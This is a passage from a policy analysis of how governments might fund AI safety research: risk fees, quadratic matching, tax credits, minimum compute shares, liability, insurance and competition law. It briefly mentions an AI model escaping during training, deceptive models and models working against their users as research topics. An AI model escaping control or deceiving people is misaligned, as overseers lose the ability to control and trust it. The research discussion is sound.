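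The American government set a precedent when it charged nuclear operators an indemnity fee for each plant. It calculated the fee by multiplying the plant's maximum power output by a fixed number. Trout objects that this formula could encourage an operator to build a smaller plant but not to run it more carefully. An AI fee based only on computing power would have the same fault.

To estimate the risk, the government would survey experts, including the developers, about once a year. Trout proposes paying the respondents using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert gives an answer and also predicts how others will answer. Answers that are more common than the group predicted earn the most. If 30 percent of experts say that a disaster is likely but the group expected only 20 percent to say so, the experts who gave that answer earn more. Answering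 honestly maximises an expert's expected payment as long as the expert believes that enough of the others will be honest too.

Developers have a reason to understate the risk. Trout suggests much larger payments for good answers, or leaving a developer's own answer out when calculating its fee. The second remedy could tempt developers to exaggerate the risk to raise their rivals' fees, so most of the people surveyed would have to be independent experts. Even then, the method rewards honesty but can't correct a mistake that most of the experts share.

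It is also unclear how much a developer could lower its own fee by being safer than its rivals. Trout's sample question is how likely an AI trained with a given amount of computing power is to cause a disaster. If the fee depended only on the answer, a careful developer and a careless one would pay the same for training runs of equal size. The careful developer's research would lower the fee for both, which would bring back the incentive to free ride. Asking about each company separately would tie each fee more closely to that company's own work, but the experts would need to know a lot about what each company was doing.

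Trout would use some of the fee revenue to match what developers give to safety research, using quadratic funding. Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl described this method in a 2019 paper on public goods. Developers and their research partners propose projects, each developer gives what it likes to each one, and public money raises the project's total to:

(√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

Here c₁ to cₙ are the developers' contributions. If four developers give $1 million each, the project gets (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)², or $16 million, of which $12 million is public money. If one developer gives $4 million alone, the project gets (√4)², or $4 million, with no public money. The rule treats wide support as a sign that a project benefits many developers, each of which would otherwise leave the others to pay.

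In the five-developer example, quadratic funding alone brings total research funding to $50 million. When all five give equal amounts, an extra dollar from one of them adds $5 to the project, which cancels out the incentive to free ride. Each developer gives $2 million, and the fund adds $40 million. The total is the same as under Falkinger's rule, but most of the money now comes from the fund.

Adding the risk fee can close the rest of the gap. Suppose the fee makes the five developers bear the public's losses equally, so that research saves each of them another 90 ln G and its value to each rises from 10 ln G to 100 ln G. With the fee but no matching, the developers would spend $100 million in total. With both, each developer gives $20 million, the fund adds $400 million and the total reaches $500 million. The fee makes developers count the harm to the public, and the matching stops them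 from relying on one another. This result requires that research lower the fee by as much as it lowers the public's expected losses.

Trout says the matching will need basic defences against collusion. Suppose four developers each have $4 million for a favourite project that is useless to the others. If each funds only its own project, the fund adds nothing. But they could agree to each put $1 million into all four projects. Each developer still spends $4 million, but each project now gets $16 million, and the fund pays $48 million in total for research that deserved no match.

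An agreement like this is easy to make among a few firms, and frontier developers already work together through the Frontier Model Forum. It is also hard to detect, because four companies supporting the same project is what the rule is meant to reward. Trout expects the projects to need little vetting, since developers will choose the ones that lower their fees most. But if developers can trade support, the government would have to look more closely at what it matches.

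Having few firms limits how much they can extract. With five contributors, the fund never adds more than $4 for every dollar they give. But a company that posed as many contributors by splitting $4 million among 100 shell companies could raise the project's total to $400 million. The government can prevent this by checking identities, which is fairly easy when it has a list of frontier developers.

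Both parts of the scheme are better supported in theory than in practice. Trout acknowledges that the truth serum and quadratic funding need more testing, and recommends setting an expiry date or gradually transferring responsibility to developers.

### Tax credits for safety research

A tax credit needs no new levy, because it reduces a tax that companies already pay. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* proposes a credit worth 25 percent of a developer's spending on AI security and responsible development. To qualify, a developer would have to spend more than in the previous year, publish its findings and maintain a publicly available policy on how it will manage the risks of more powerful models. It could leave out details that would create a security risk. The credit would end after ten years unless Congress renewed it.

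In the five-developer example, a 25 percent credit on all research would raise the total from $10 million to about $13.3 million. The government would give up $3.3 million in tax and get $3.3 million more research, worth about $130 million to the public. That is a good return, but raising the total to $50 million would require an 80 percent credit, and raising it to $500 million would require a 98 percent credit, with taxpayers paying for nearly all of the research.

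The credit might be worth much less than 25 percent. Haykel imagines a developer with $1 billion in profit and $40 million in qualifying spending. A true credit would cut the developer's tax by a quarter of that spending, or $10 million. But Haykel describes the $10 million as income on which the developer would pay no tax. At the federal corporate tax rate of 21 percent, this would save the developer only $2.1 million, or about 5 cents for each dollar of research. Total research in the five-developer example would rise to only $10.6 million.

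The rule that a developer must spend more than it did the previous year is meant to stop companies from claiming the credit for research they would have done anyway, but it could reward uneven spending. A developer that spent $40 million every year would never qualify. One that alternated between $20 million and $60 million would do the same amount of research over time and get $15 million every second year, assuming the credit applied to all its spending, as in Haykel's example. Comparing spending with an average over several years would make alternating less profitable.

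Rapid growth weakens the rule too. A developer that already planned to raise its safety spending from $40 million to $60 million could claim $15 million without changing its plans. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose about sevenfold in the first seven months of 2026, so a safety budget that only kept pace with revenue would have qualified easily. The government could give the credit only to developers whose safety spending grew faster than their revenue or their total research budget.

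A company that is losing money, as OpenAI is, also gets little from an ordinary tax credit, because it owes little or no income tax. Haykel suggests paying loss-making developers in cash or letting them transfer the credit to another company. A discount on a revenue levy wouldn't have this problem, because a company owes the levy even when it makes a loss.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's list of qualifying research is broad, covering data privacy, bias and how people work with AI as well as alignment and security. Customers already want some of this work, so developers may do it without the credit. The publication rule at least lets rivals use the results, but it also makes the credit less attractive to a developer that sees its safety methods as a commercial advantage.

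In *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, Eyal and Arbel, law professors at the University of Alabama, propose combining credits with penalties. They would reward basic and applied safety research, give consumers a credit for buying safe AI, impose rising tax penalties on companies that don't comply, and spend the penalty money on public safety research. According to an automatically generated summary on Arbel's website (2025), the penalties would include tax surcharges and the repayment of earlier tax benefits. The consumer credit would apply to products certified as safe and reliable, just as some tax credits apply to energy-efficient goods.

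The consumer credit differs from the other incentives because it rewards a safe product no matter how little the developer spent on making it safe. It would do less about dangers that arise before a sale, such as a model escaping during training. It could also reward a developer for selling a safe chatbot while running a more dangerous system internally.

The penalties would give careless developers a reason to change. Like any charge meant to discourage something, they would raise less money as they succeeded. Falling revenue would suit research into problems that the violations had revealed, but a public laboratory that needed steady funding for ten years would have to get it elsewhere.

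According to the same summary on Arbel's website, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) could run such a scheme because it already assesses claims for research tax credits. Companies would have to document their safety work in detail. Using the IRS would be quicker than setting up a new agency, though tax inspectors would probably need help from AI researchers to judge the claims.

### Minimum shares of research budgets or computing power

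A government could simply require every developer to do a certain amount of safety research. In *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, as Gan reports. In Gan's main example, a third of the computing power used for research would be about 18 percent of all computing power, more than three times the 5 percent that goes to safety.

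Seger and colleagues suggested in 2023 that developers could agree to commit a percentage of their profits or research hours to safety, but didn't name a figure. A share of research hours would apply even to developers that make no profit.

The AI Futures Project would set the minimum as a share of computing power. It suggests long-run minimums of 25 percent for safety research and 70 percent for serving customers, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research. The group also wants to slow AI development, and the two minimums would do that even if the safety research achieved little. It calls the proposals tentative and says it spent less than a week on them.

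The AI Futures Project would make developers publish the results of everything they did with the safety share of their computing power, along with most of the code, instead of asking officials to decide what counts as safety research. A developer that used this computing power to make its models more capable would pay for the work and then have to give it to its rivals. Independent auditors with access to each developer's records would check that it had published everything required.

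However, publication could make the research less useful, because developers might keep their best models and methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them. Researchers would then study systems that differed from the ones that mattered. The AI Futures Project would allow some exceptions to publication, such as code that reveals a model's design, and let researchers ask the auditors for others. It also considers an alternative in which auditors check that the research is about safety and estimate how much it would improve the company's models.

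Because of these uncertainties, the AI Futures Project would set the minimum at about 5 percent at first, a share low enough to do little harm if developers used all of it for capability research. It would raise the minimum towards 25 percent once the rules seemed to work. If developers already use 5 percent for safety, as Gan assumes, the first stage would mostly lead them to publish more research, not to do more.

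In Gan's model, the opposite order works better during the most dangerous period. A constant safety share of about 15 percent, taken from customers' computing power, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. Starting at 26 percent and later dropping to 5 percent lowers the chance to 52 percent, with the same total loss of services to customers. Early research does more good because it reduces the danger for the rest of the period. The two plans are compatible if the trial starts well before the most dangerous period, and the AI Futures Project wants to start one immediately.

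A minimum share prevents free riding by forcing every developer to take part, but it gives them no reason to exceed the minimum. A developer that complies as cheaply as possible has the same legal standing as one that does excellent work.

### Paying for spending or for lower risk

The designs put different costs on the state and reward different things.

| Design | Cost to the state | Must developers share their results? | What it rewards |
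|---|---|---|---|
| Offset | Levy revenue that developers spend themselves | Only if the law adds a publication rule | Research spending, up to the amount of the levy |
| Falkinger's rule | None, apart from administration | Only if the law adds a publication rule | Spending more than other developers |
| Trout's scheme | Matching money from the fees, and compensation after a disaster | No publication rule | Lower estimated risk, and research that several developers support |
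| Americans for Responsible Innovation's credit | Lost tax revenue | Yes, with security exceptions | Spending more than in the previous year |
| Eyal and Arbel's tax measures | Lost tax revenue, partly recovered through penalties | They must document the work for the tax authority | Research, certified products and compliance |
| AI Futures Project's minimum share | Checking compliance | Yes, with some exceptions | Nothing beyond the required share |

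A reward for spending can favour expensive research over good research. Suppose one developer removes a danger with a $1 million change to its training, while another achieves the same with a $50 million programme. A 25 percent credit would give the first developer $250,000 and the second $12.5 million. A fee based on risk would fall by the same amount for both, and it would also reward precautions that aren't research, such as better security or a decision not to train a dangerous model.

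But it is much easier for tax officials to check what a company spent than how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. A risk-based fee would depend on expert opinion, and companies would have a strong reason to influence the experts. The AI Futures Project expects such pressure under another of its proposals, in which outside assessors would estimate each developer's risk and the government would set a monthly limit. It still considers that proposal its best guess at the ideal system, provided the assessors are competent.

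The AI Futures Project also warns that a risk limit may do too little for long-term safety research, because a developer can meet it by keeping its current systems safe. An annual risk fee could have the same problem. A ten-year project to understand how AI systems form their goals would cost a developer money every year, yet might not lower its fee until it produced something that worked. A credit for research spending would cover part of the cost from the first year, whether or not the project succeeded.

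## The case for relying on customers, liability and insurance instead

A levy needs officials to set its rate, and a fee tied to contributions needs someone to decide what counts as safety research. Opponents of both would rather rely on people with money at stake. A business that dislikes a model's mistakes can buy from another developer, a court can make a developer pay for harm, and an insurer can charge a careless developer more than a careful one. None of them has to define safety research to give developers a financial reason to prevent accidents.

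### Safety that customers will pay for

Much safety work is close to a private good, because most of the benefit goes to the buyer. A travel agency loses business if its AI chatbot gives customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, so it will pay more for a model that doesn't. Tsoy (2026) uses this example in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* to introduce a mathematical model of how much safety such payments would buy.

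In the model, one developer sells several competing firms access to its AI system. The developer first decides how much safety training to do, then negotiates a fee with each firm. Each firm can add safety training of its own before it competes for customers. The firms bear all the losses from accidents, such as fines and damaged reputations. The developer bears none directly, but it recovers its investment in safety through higher fees, because a safer system is worth more to the firms.

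Competition gives each firm an extra reason to prevent accidents, because a firm with lower costs takes business from its rivals. On Tsoy's assumptions, a firm's gain from lowering its own costs, divided by the whole industry's gain, is:

(2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ)

Here m is the number of firms and γ measures how similar their products are, from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones. With five firms and a γ of 0.5, the ratio is about 2.3, so for every $1 million the industry gains, the firm with the safer chatbot gains $2.3 million and its rivals together lose $1.3 million. If doubling the safety training halves the avoidable accident costs, the firms aim for about 50 percent more training than would maximise their joint profits. That is still about 3 percent less than the best amount for the firms and their customers together, although firms with more similar products can exceed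 that amount too.

More competitors don't always make products safer, because each firm sells less and so saves less by making each sale safer. In the same example, going from two firms to five reduces the training behind each product by about 17 percent, unless the developer does so much training that the firms add none.

The developer may do too little because it gets only part of the value its safety work creates. Suppose it can negotiate fees worth half that value. It stops when another $1 of training brings the firms only $2 in total, although the developer and the firms together would gain from continuing until another $1 brought the firms only $1. The firms would be better off paying it to do more, but each negotiates separately, after the developer has decided what to spend. Fees per token, which bring in most of Anthropic's revenue, weaken the developer's incentive more than flat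 subscriptions do.

Tsoy describes several ways regulators could raise safety. They could audit the developer's model, set a minimum standard for the finished products, increase fines or subsidise safety training. Audits and fines need no extra public money but reduce profits, and a very strict standard could drive the developer out of the market. A subsidy could make up for the firms' failure to pay the developer enough, and the government could cover part of the cost by taxing the companies involved. Something like a levy may therefore be useful even in a market where customers pay for a good deal of safety.

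*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how a minimum standard can make products less safe. In its model, a developer builds a general-purpose AI, a specialist adapts it for a particular use, and the two share the revenue. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the developer brings the AI to a safety level of 6 and a medical software company raises it to 10. If the developer stopped at 3, the software company would stop at 7, and both would lose revenue. Now suppose the law requires the software company to reach 9. The developer can stop at 3 because the software company must make up the difference, and the finished product has a safety level of 9 instead of the 10 it had without the law.

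In Tsoy's model, a minimum that the firms already meet has no effect, because they top up the training to the same total whatever the developer has done. The disagreement therefore depends on whether a company that starts with a less safe model ends up with a less safe product. Both results come from theory, not data on real companies. Laufer and colleagues also find that well-chosen standards for both companies can raise safety and profits together, since each can invest knowing that the other must do its part. This supports regulating developers as well as their customers, which doesn't require a research fund.

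Customers have much less reason to pay for the safety of strangers. A hospital will pay for accurate diagnoses, but it gains almost nothing from research that stops the same AI model from helping a terrorist design a virus. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that more training data can reduce. Tsoy's model is therefore good support for leaving chatbot reliability to the market, but not disaster prevention.

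### The research companies chose to publish

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) found 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorted them by subject. They also asked whether each kind of research would help a company's reputation, prepare it for regulation or make its products more useful.

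| Kind of research | Papers | Main commercial reasons for or against it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | 31 | Makes models more helpful and less offensive |
| Understanding a model's inner workings | 19 | May help design better models and meet rules on explaining decisions |
| Reliability in unusual situations | 10 | Lets companies sell AI for higher-stakes work |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | 9 | Helps satisfy regulators and reassure the public |
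| Honesty, power-seeking and removing dangerous knowledge | 8 | Strong for honesty, weaker for the others |
| New designs that are safe from the start | 2 | Unlikely to improve current products |
| Small models built to misbehave, for study | 1 | May alarm the public and increase legal risk |
| Safety when several AI systems interact | 0 | Hard to say who is to blame for a failure |
| Controlling models that may be working against their users | 0 | Could allow wider use of models that aren't fully trusted |

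Companies had a commercial reason to work on the first four subjects, which account for 69 of the 80 papers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. The method began as a safety technique and also made chatbots much more useful.

Delaney and colleagues expected research on three subjects to progress slowly without outside funding: new designs, models built to misbehave, and interactions between AI systems. These subjects offer companies little in the near future. Research on interactions should become more useful as companies sell more AI agents, but a company can still hope someone else will be blamed when several systems fail together. In 2010, a crash briefly erased about a trillion dollars in stock market value, partly because of unforeseen interactions between trading programs.

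Commercial incentives only loosely match the pattern of research. Customers rarely see research on a model's inner workings, yet it was the second most common subject, and Anthropic wrote most of the papers on it. Anthropic's researchers also pioneered the study of models built to misbehave, despite its weak business case. The study's count leaves out unpublished work and some papers whose first author worked elsewhere. For example, some relevant DeepMind work on interactions between AI systems didn't meet the study's criteria.

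The count is also out of date. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to do more research on honesty, and Anthropic's 2026 experiment with automated researchers, which included work on lying under pressure, fits that prediction. The older figures are still useful for deciding where a public fund would add most, because the commercial reasons for neglecting a subject can persist after the figures are out of date.

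### Making rivals share the cost of a disaster

Liability gives developers a reason to protect strangers as well as customers. A developer that expects to pay for any harm it causes will fund research as long as each extra dollar saves more than a dollar in expected damages. No official has to choose the projects, and the developer probably knows more than a regulator about which ones would work.

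Liability gives developers less incentive to reduce risk when the potential damage exceeds what they can pay. Suppose a developer has $100 billion in assets and a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing a $500 billion disaster. The expected harm is $500 million a year, but the developer expects to pay only $100 million because a disaster would bankrupt it. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Research that halved the risk would be worth $250 million a year to society but only $50 million to the company.

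In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, Friedman proposes shared residual liability. If a frontier developer causes a catastrophe and can't pay for all the damage, the other frontier developers must cover the rest. The idea comes from the American state associations that pay policyholders when an insurance company fails. In the paper's example of a catastrophe that causes $500 billion in damage, the developer responsible and the other four would each pay $100 billion, so the victims would be paid in full.

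The rule would also give developers a reason to share safety tools. Suppose one of the five invents a tool that halves the risk of disaster. Under ordinary liability, the tool saves its inventor $50 million a year in expected damages whether or not its rivals have it. Under shared liability, giving the tool to the other four saves the inventor a further $200 million, because it would otherwise have to help pay for their disasters. That could outweigh the commercial advantage of keeping the tool secret. Friedman also expects developers to monitor each other and perhaps form a mutual insurance fund, as many large American law firms have done despite competing for clients.

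Shared liability makes the industry take account of the public's losses, but it doesn't stop free riding within the industry. The tool is worth $1.25 billion a year to the five developers together but only $250 million to its inventor, so no developer would pay for it alone if it cost $300 million a year to develop. If the developers in the earlier example shared the public's losses equally, total research would reach only $100 million, as it did under a risk fee without matching money. The five would then have a commercial reason to agree on the full $500 million, but each would still prefer the others to pay.

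Much also depends on how the law divides the cost among developers. Under Friedman's proposal, riskier developers would owe more, and a formula could estimate risk from quantities such as computing power and AI revenue. That formula would have the same fault as the nuclear indemnity fee, because a developer could reduce its share by staying small but not by being careful. To reward care, the formula would have to measure safety practices, and officials would then have to make many of the judgements that opponents of levies hoped to avoid.

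The worst disasters would cause more damage than even the whole industry could pay for. Friedman cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Five developers worth $1 trillion each could pay less than a third of that, and a catastrophe might destroy much of their value before anyone collected damages. If AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to bring a claim. Shared liability increases the maximum loss that developers have to take into account, but Friedman accepts that it can't eliminate catastrophic risk by itself.

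Moving existing liability from one company to another may achieve little. In an extension of the model, Tsoy finds that when a regulator transfers part of the firms' liability to the developer, the developer charges them higher fees and nobody invests more in safety. Adding new liability does increase investment if more safety training can prevent most of the accidents. If it can't, the extra cost mainly reduces profits, and companies may invest less. Making developers liable for harm to strangers that currently goes uncompensated is therefore more promising than making them liable for accidents that their customers already pay for.

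Liability can also discourage research into dangers. A company that builds a deceptive model for research creates evidence that it knew its products might deceive people. Delaney and colleagues warn that a court might then be more likely to find the company negligent after an accident. Like an annual risk fee, liability gives developers little reason to fund research that takes ten years, because they may never have to pay the damages that the research would reduce.

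Some people who prefer private solutions want less liability for careful developers. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes letting developers volunteer for inspection by government-authorised private bodies. Developers certified as meeting a higher standard of care would gain protection from tort claims (lawsuits for damages) over customers' misuse of their models. Ball wants to encourage research on making models follow human intentions and stay under control, so an inspector could require some of it. But a certified developer would have less reason to fund research on misuse beyond what the inspector required.

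### Insurers that pay for research

Insurance can compensate victims when a developer has too little money to do so, and it gives the insurer a stake in preventing accidents. It also creates moral hazard, because a developer whose insurer pays for accidents has less reason to avoid them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers' efforts to prevent accidents outweigh the moral hazard.

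An insurer can charge customers more for risky behaviour, make them pay part of each loss, inspect their operations or refuse to cover them. Some insurers have also funded safety research and spread safer technology among their customers. Others have charged too little to win business, or encouraged customers to meet requirements only on paper and hide information. Insurance therefore does not reliably make an industry safer. Trout concludes that its effect depends on the kind of risk, the customer, the insurer and the market.

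Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophic harm to outsiders, because market pressure already encourages companies to prevent accidents that hurt their own customers. Frontier AI seems to Trout like a suitable industry because developers are racing for customers, many founders are probably overconfident, and one company's disaster could damage the reputation of all of them, as the Three Mile Island accident did for nuclear power. Another reason is that developers do too little safety research, partly because they have to pay for it in advance and partly because of the same spillovers that supporters of public funding cite.

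Trout thinks the best arrangement would be a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers), covering a few major developers for the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. A single insurer would be well placed to fund shared research because it would save all the claims that a widely shared safety method prevented, whereas an insurer covering one of five developers would save only a fifth of them. The single insurer could also give the method to every member without worrying about helping a competitor.

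The more of the damage the mutual covers, the more research it would want to fund. In the five-developer example, if it covered all of the public's losses, its members would gain from spending the full $500 million on research. If it covered a tenth, the best total for them would fall to $95 million. An insurer can only cover what it can pay, so it would struggle, as developers would, to cover a disaster costing trillions of dollars. It would also have no past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium.

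A mutual insurer owned by AI developers could be more patient than a court or an ordinary insurer. If it expected to insure the same developers in ten years, it would benefit from research that took that long. But when money was short, its owners might prefer lower premiums to a study with no early results. A mutual would also have little reason to study harms its members were not liable for, such as a failure that nobody could trace to a particular developer.

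Trout doesn't expect such an insurer to appear without government action, and proposes a law requiring developers to buy the insurance. They couldn't meet the requirement with a pure captive, an insurer that a company sets up to cover only itself. If part of the compulsory premium went to research, developers would be paying something very like a levy. The main advantage over a government fund is that the insurer would lose its own money if it chose useless projects. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the study.

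### Pooling research without breaking competition law

Developers could also end free riding by agreeing to share the cost of research. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists ways to cooperate, including testing each other's models, reporting accidents to each other and sharing computing power for safety work. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. The tests covered only models that were already public, so neither company could warn the other about a danger before release.

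Competition law may discourage closer cooperation. The main American law against anticompetitive agreements is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits restraints of trade. Courts usually treat deals to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as illegal whatever their purpose, under the per se rule. They usually judge other agreements, including most joint research, under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A joint project on detecting deception in AI models would therefore have a reasonable defence. But state governments and private companies can sue as well as the federal authorities, and a developer may avoid a useful project rather than test that defence in court.

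Felstead sees a considerable risk of breaking the Sherman Act if developers sign a contract to pause development whenever one of their models fails a safety test, since a court could regard the pause as an agreement to restrict output. The risk is small if each company decides independently to pause. If an independent auditor tells all the developers when to stop, they have a better argument that a court should apply the rule of reason, but they might still lose. A pause required by law would not break the Act.

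A private agreement to pay for research differs from a levy in a similar way. Developers might promise not to undercut each other's prices so that they could all afford more safety work. Felstead warns that a court could treat this as price fixing, even if every dollar went to research. If the government imposed a levy that raised prices by the same amount, developers could pay it without breaking the law.

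Clearer competition rules would help developers that want to cooperate on safety. In 2024, Anthropic asked American regulators for guidance on what safety work competitors could do together. Ball argues that a government or private third party should pass safety information between companies, because companies that exchange it directly risk breaking competition law. Members of the Frontier Model Forum already have an agreement to share information.

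Competition law is probably not the main reason developers pool so little money, since it hasn't stopped the Forum from running the small AI Safety Fund. A legal exemption would remove one obstacle to a larger fund. But without new liability, the developers in the five-developer example would still stop at $50 million, and they would spend the money first on research that helped them sell their products.

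## Whether safety research can be measured well enough to tax or credit

A flat levy on revenue doesn't require anyone to know how much safety research a developer does, and neither does liability or insurance. Officials need to define safety research only when they give the levy money away, and they can then judge each proposal separately and reject doubtful ones.

Credits, offsets and minimum shares depend on a count of all the safety work a developer does. Each project the developer counts lowers its bill or brings it closer to the minimum, so supporters of these schemes have to show that someone outside the company can check the count. That is hard because the same research can make a model both safer and more capable, and because a developer can relabel work it already does as safety research.

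### Research that serves both purposes

Learning from human feedback serves both safety and product development, and it was the subject of 31 of the 80 company safety papers that Delaney and colleagues counted. Excluding it as product development would cut the count by 39 percent, but counting it as safety research would reward developers for making products that people like.

Safety tests have a similar problem. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether the models that score well on safety tests are simply the more able ones. They combined the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, covering subjects such as mathematics and medicine, into one score for each model. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted average that captures the most variation between models, in this case about 71 percent. They then compared the models'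 ranking on that score with their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 100 percent means the two rankings are identical, and −100 percent means one is the reverse of the other.

| What a high score on the safety test means | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|
| Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
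| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Giving good answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| Resisting prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards | −31.4% |
| Not flattering users | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety tests correlated closely with general ability. The ability tests correlated with each other at 67.5 percent on average, so the first four tests in the table measured little besides ability. A developer could improve its results on them by training a larger model and present this as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

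A reward for high scores on the last two tests would have the opposite fault. Less able models score higher because they contain less knowledge about weapons, so the money would go to developers with weak models. Comparing the same model before and after the research would be better, as Anthropic did in its experiment with automated researchers. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will follow such a rule voluntarily, because researchers have often ignored similar ones.

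The choice of measure also matters, because a developer could pick whichever one made its work look better unless the law specified one. Calibration is an example. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70 percent of the time when it is 70 percent confident. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5 percent correlation with models' accuracy. Another measure, which leaves out the part of the Brier score that depends on accuracy, had a correlation of 20.1 percent.

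These models date from 2024 or earlier, and the correlations have probably changed since. Ren and colleagues suspected that some tests built from misleading examples once measured something separate from ability but stopped doing so as models improved. A list of approved tests in a tax law could go out of date in the same way. The correlations also describe tests, not research projects, so an inspector can't use them to decide whether a particular project deserves a credit.

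Anthropic, a developer, has made a more recent attempt at classification. The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI* reports that about 6 percent of the computing power the company used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety. Anthropic classed research as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally. If such research took another 8 percent, the safety share would be 6 percent under Anthropic's rule and 14 percent under a rule that counted it as safety, so whether the company met a 10 percent minimum would depend on which rule applied.

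A strict rule may do less damage than it seems to, since developers would probably fund research that improves their products anyway. But it would discourage them from reporting that a safety method had also made a model more capable.

### What the classification is worth

Gan models whether customers or capability research should give up computing power, and allows for safety work that also advances capability. In the model, a regulator has to divide the computing power before it knows how safety research works. In three of the model's 13 possibilities for how it works, each unit of computing power spent on safety also advances capability as much as a fifth of a unit spent on capability research.

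In the main case, the regulator's best choice is to leave capability research at 50 percent of computing power and raise safety research from 5 to 14.5 percent. In the ten possibilities without any benefit to capability, a fully informed regulator could not have chosen a better fixed division. In the other three, the chance of catastrophe is up to 5.9 percentage points higher than it would be with an informed choice.

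Most of that loss is a missed opportunity. With the same amount of computing power and an equally able research model, the extra safety work speeds up capability research by about 1.8 percent and raises the chance of catastrophe only from 58.1 to 58.7 percent. But faster progress also brings customers better services sooner, so an informed regulator could take more computing power for safety without exceeding its limit on what customers lose.

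Knowing whether safety work advances capability would remove the 5.9-point loss, but knowing whether safety research was unusually unproductive would not reduce it. This supports paying inspectors to look for effects on capability, though Gan assumes that they can classify the work perfectly and at no cost. A real developer with a tax bill would also have a reason to mislabel its work, while the developer in the model has no aims of its own and so never does.

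### Relabelling in China's research tax incentive

China gave tax cuts to firms whose spending on research and development exceeded a set percentage of their sales. The percentage depended on the size of the firm, and Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) used a major reform of corporate tax in 2008 to study how firms responded. Such a threshold gives firms just below it a strong reason to relabel other spending as research. Suppose the threshold is 3 percent and a firm with $100 million in sales spends $2.8 million on research. If the firm moves just over $200,000 of office costs into its research accounts, it gets the whole tax cut.

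Some firms did relabel administrative costs in this way. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) used tax records and a model of firms' decisions to estimate that relabelling accounted for 24.2 percent of reported R&D. The policy also seems to have produced real research, since relabelling explained only part of the increase in reported R&D.

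Relabelling costs taxpayers more when the credit is more generous. If 24.2 percent of the safety research that developers reported was false, only about 76 cents of each reported dollar would have gone to safety research. A 25 percent credit would then cost taxpayers 33 cents for each dollar of actual safety research. A 98 percent credit, which gave the best total in the earlier five-developer example, would cost them $1.29, more than a grant that paid for the whole project. The share of false claims would probably rise with the credit, since developers would get the same credit for relabelling a dollar of other spending as for spending one on safety research, and relabelling costs almost nothing.

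AI companies may find it easier to relabel capability work as safety research than Chinese manufacturers found it to relabel office rent as research, because safety and capability teams run similar experiments on the same chips. But there are only a few frontier developers, so inspectors could examine each far more closely than a tax office can examine thousands of manufacturers.

### A developer that relabels half of its product testing

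A hypothetical developer with $5 billion in revenue would owe $50 million a year under a 1 percent levy. If it spent $20 million a year on safety research and $40 million on testing its products, it could reclassify half of the testing budget and report $40 million of safety research without doing any additional work.

An offset lets the developer subtract its own research from the levy, which cuts its annual bill from $30 million to $10 million. The public research fund loses the $20 million that the developer saves each year, so total research falls. The saving would be zero if the developer already did enough real research to cancel the levy.

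Under Americans for Responsible Innovation's 25 percent credit, spending must exceed the previous year's, but in Haykel's example the credit then applies to all of that year's spending. The developer here would receive $10 million in the first year, assuming the credit reduces its tax dollar for dollar. In the second year it would report $40 million again and receive nothing.

It could save much more by relabelling gradually. If it moved another $2 million of testing into the safety accounts each year, its reported spending would rise and it would qualify for the credit every year. The table shows the savings over the ten years the credit would last.

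| Scheme | First year, relabelling all at once | Ten years, relabelling all at once | Ten years, relabelling $2 million more each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset against the levy | $20 million | $200 million | $110 million |
| 25% credit on all spending, if it exceeds last year's | $10 million | $10 million | $77.5 million |
| 25% credit on the increase over last year's spending | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million |
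| Either credit, with last year's accounts relabelled too | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

A past baseline therefore works much better if the credit applies only to the increase. Applying the new labels to the previous year's accounts removes all the gain from relabelling, but inspectors would need records detailed enough to find the same kind of testing in both years. They would also need an honest starting figure, because a developer that expected a credit could classify as little as possible as safety research in the year before the law took effect, then report the difference as growth.

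### Counting computing power instead of money

Computing power is easier to check than a research budget. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out that frontier models need thousands of specialised chips in large data centres, which outsiders can detect and measure. They suggest requiring developers and cloud companies to report the computing power they use for training. They also discuss monitoring what the chips are doing while protecting private data, but warn that monitoring could leak commercial secrets.

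The amount of computing power a developer has does not show what the developer uses it for. Gan notes that cloud companies can see whether a customer is training a model or running one, but find it harder to tell safety research from capability research. An experiment that trains a model to reject false claims might look the same from outside as one that trains it to answer more questions correctly.

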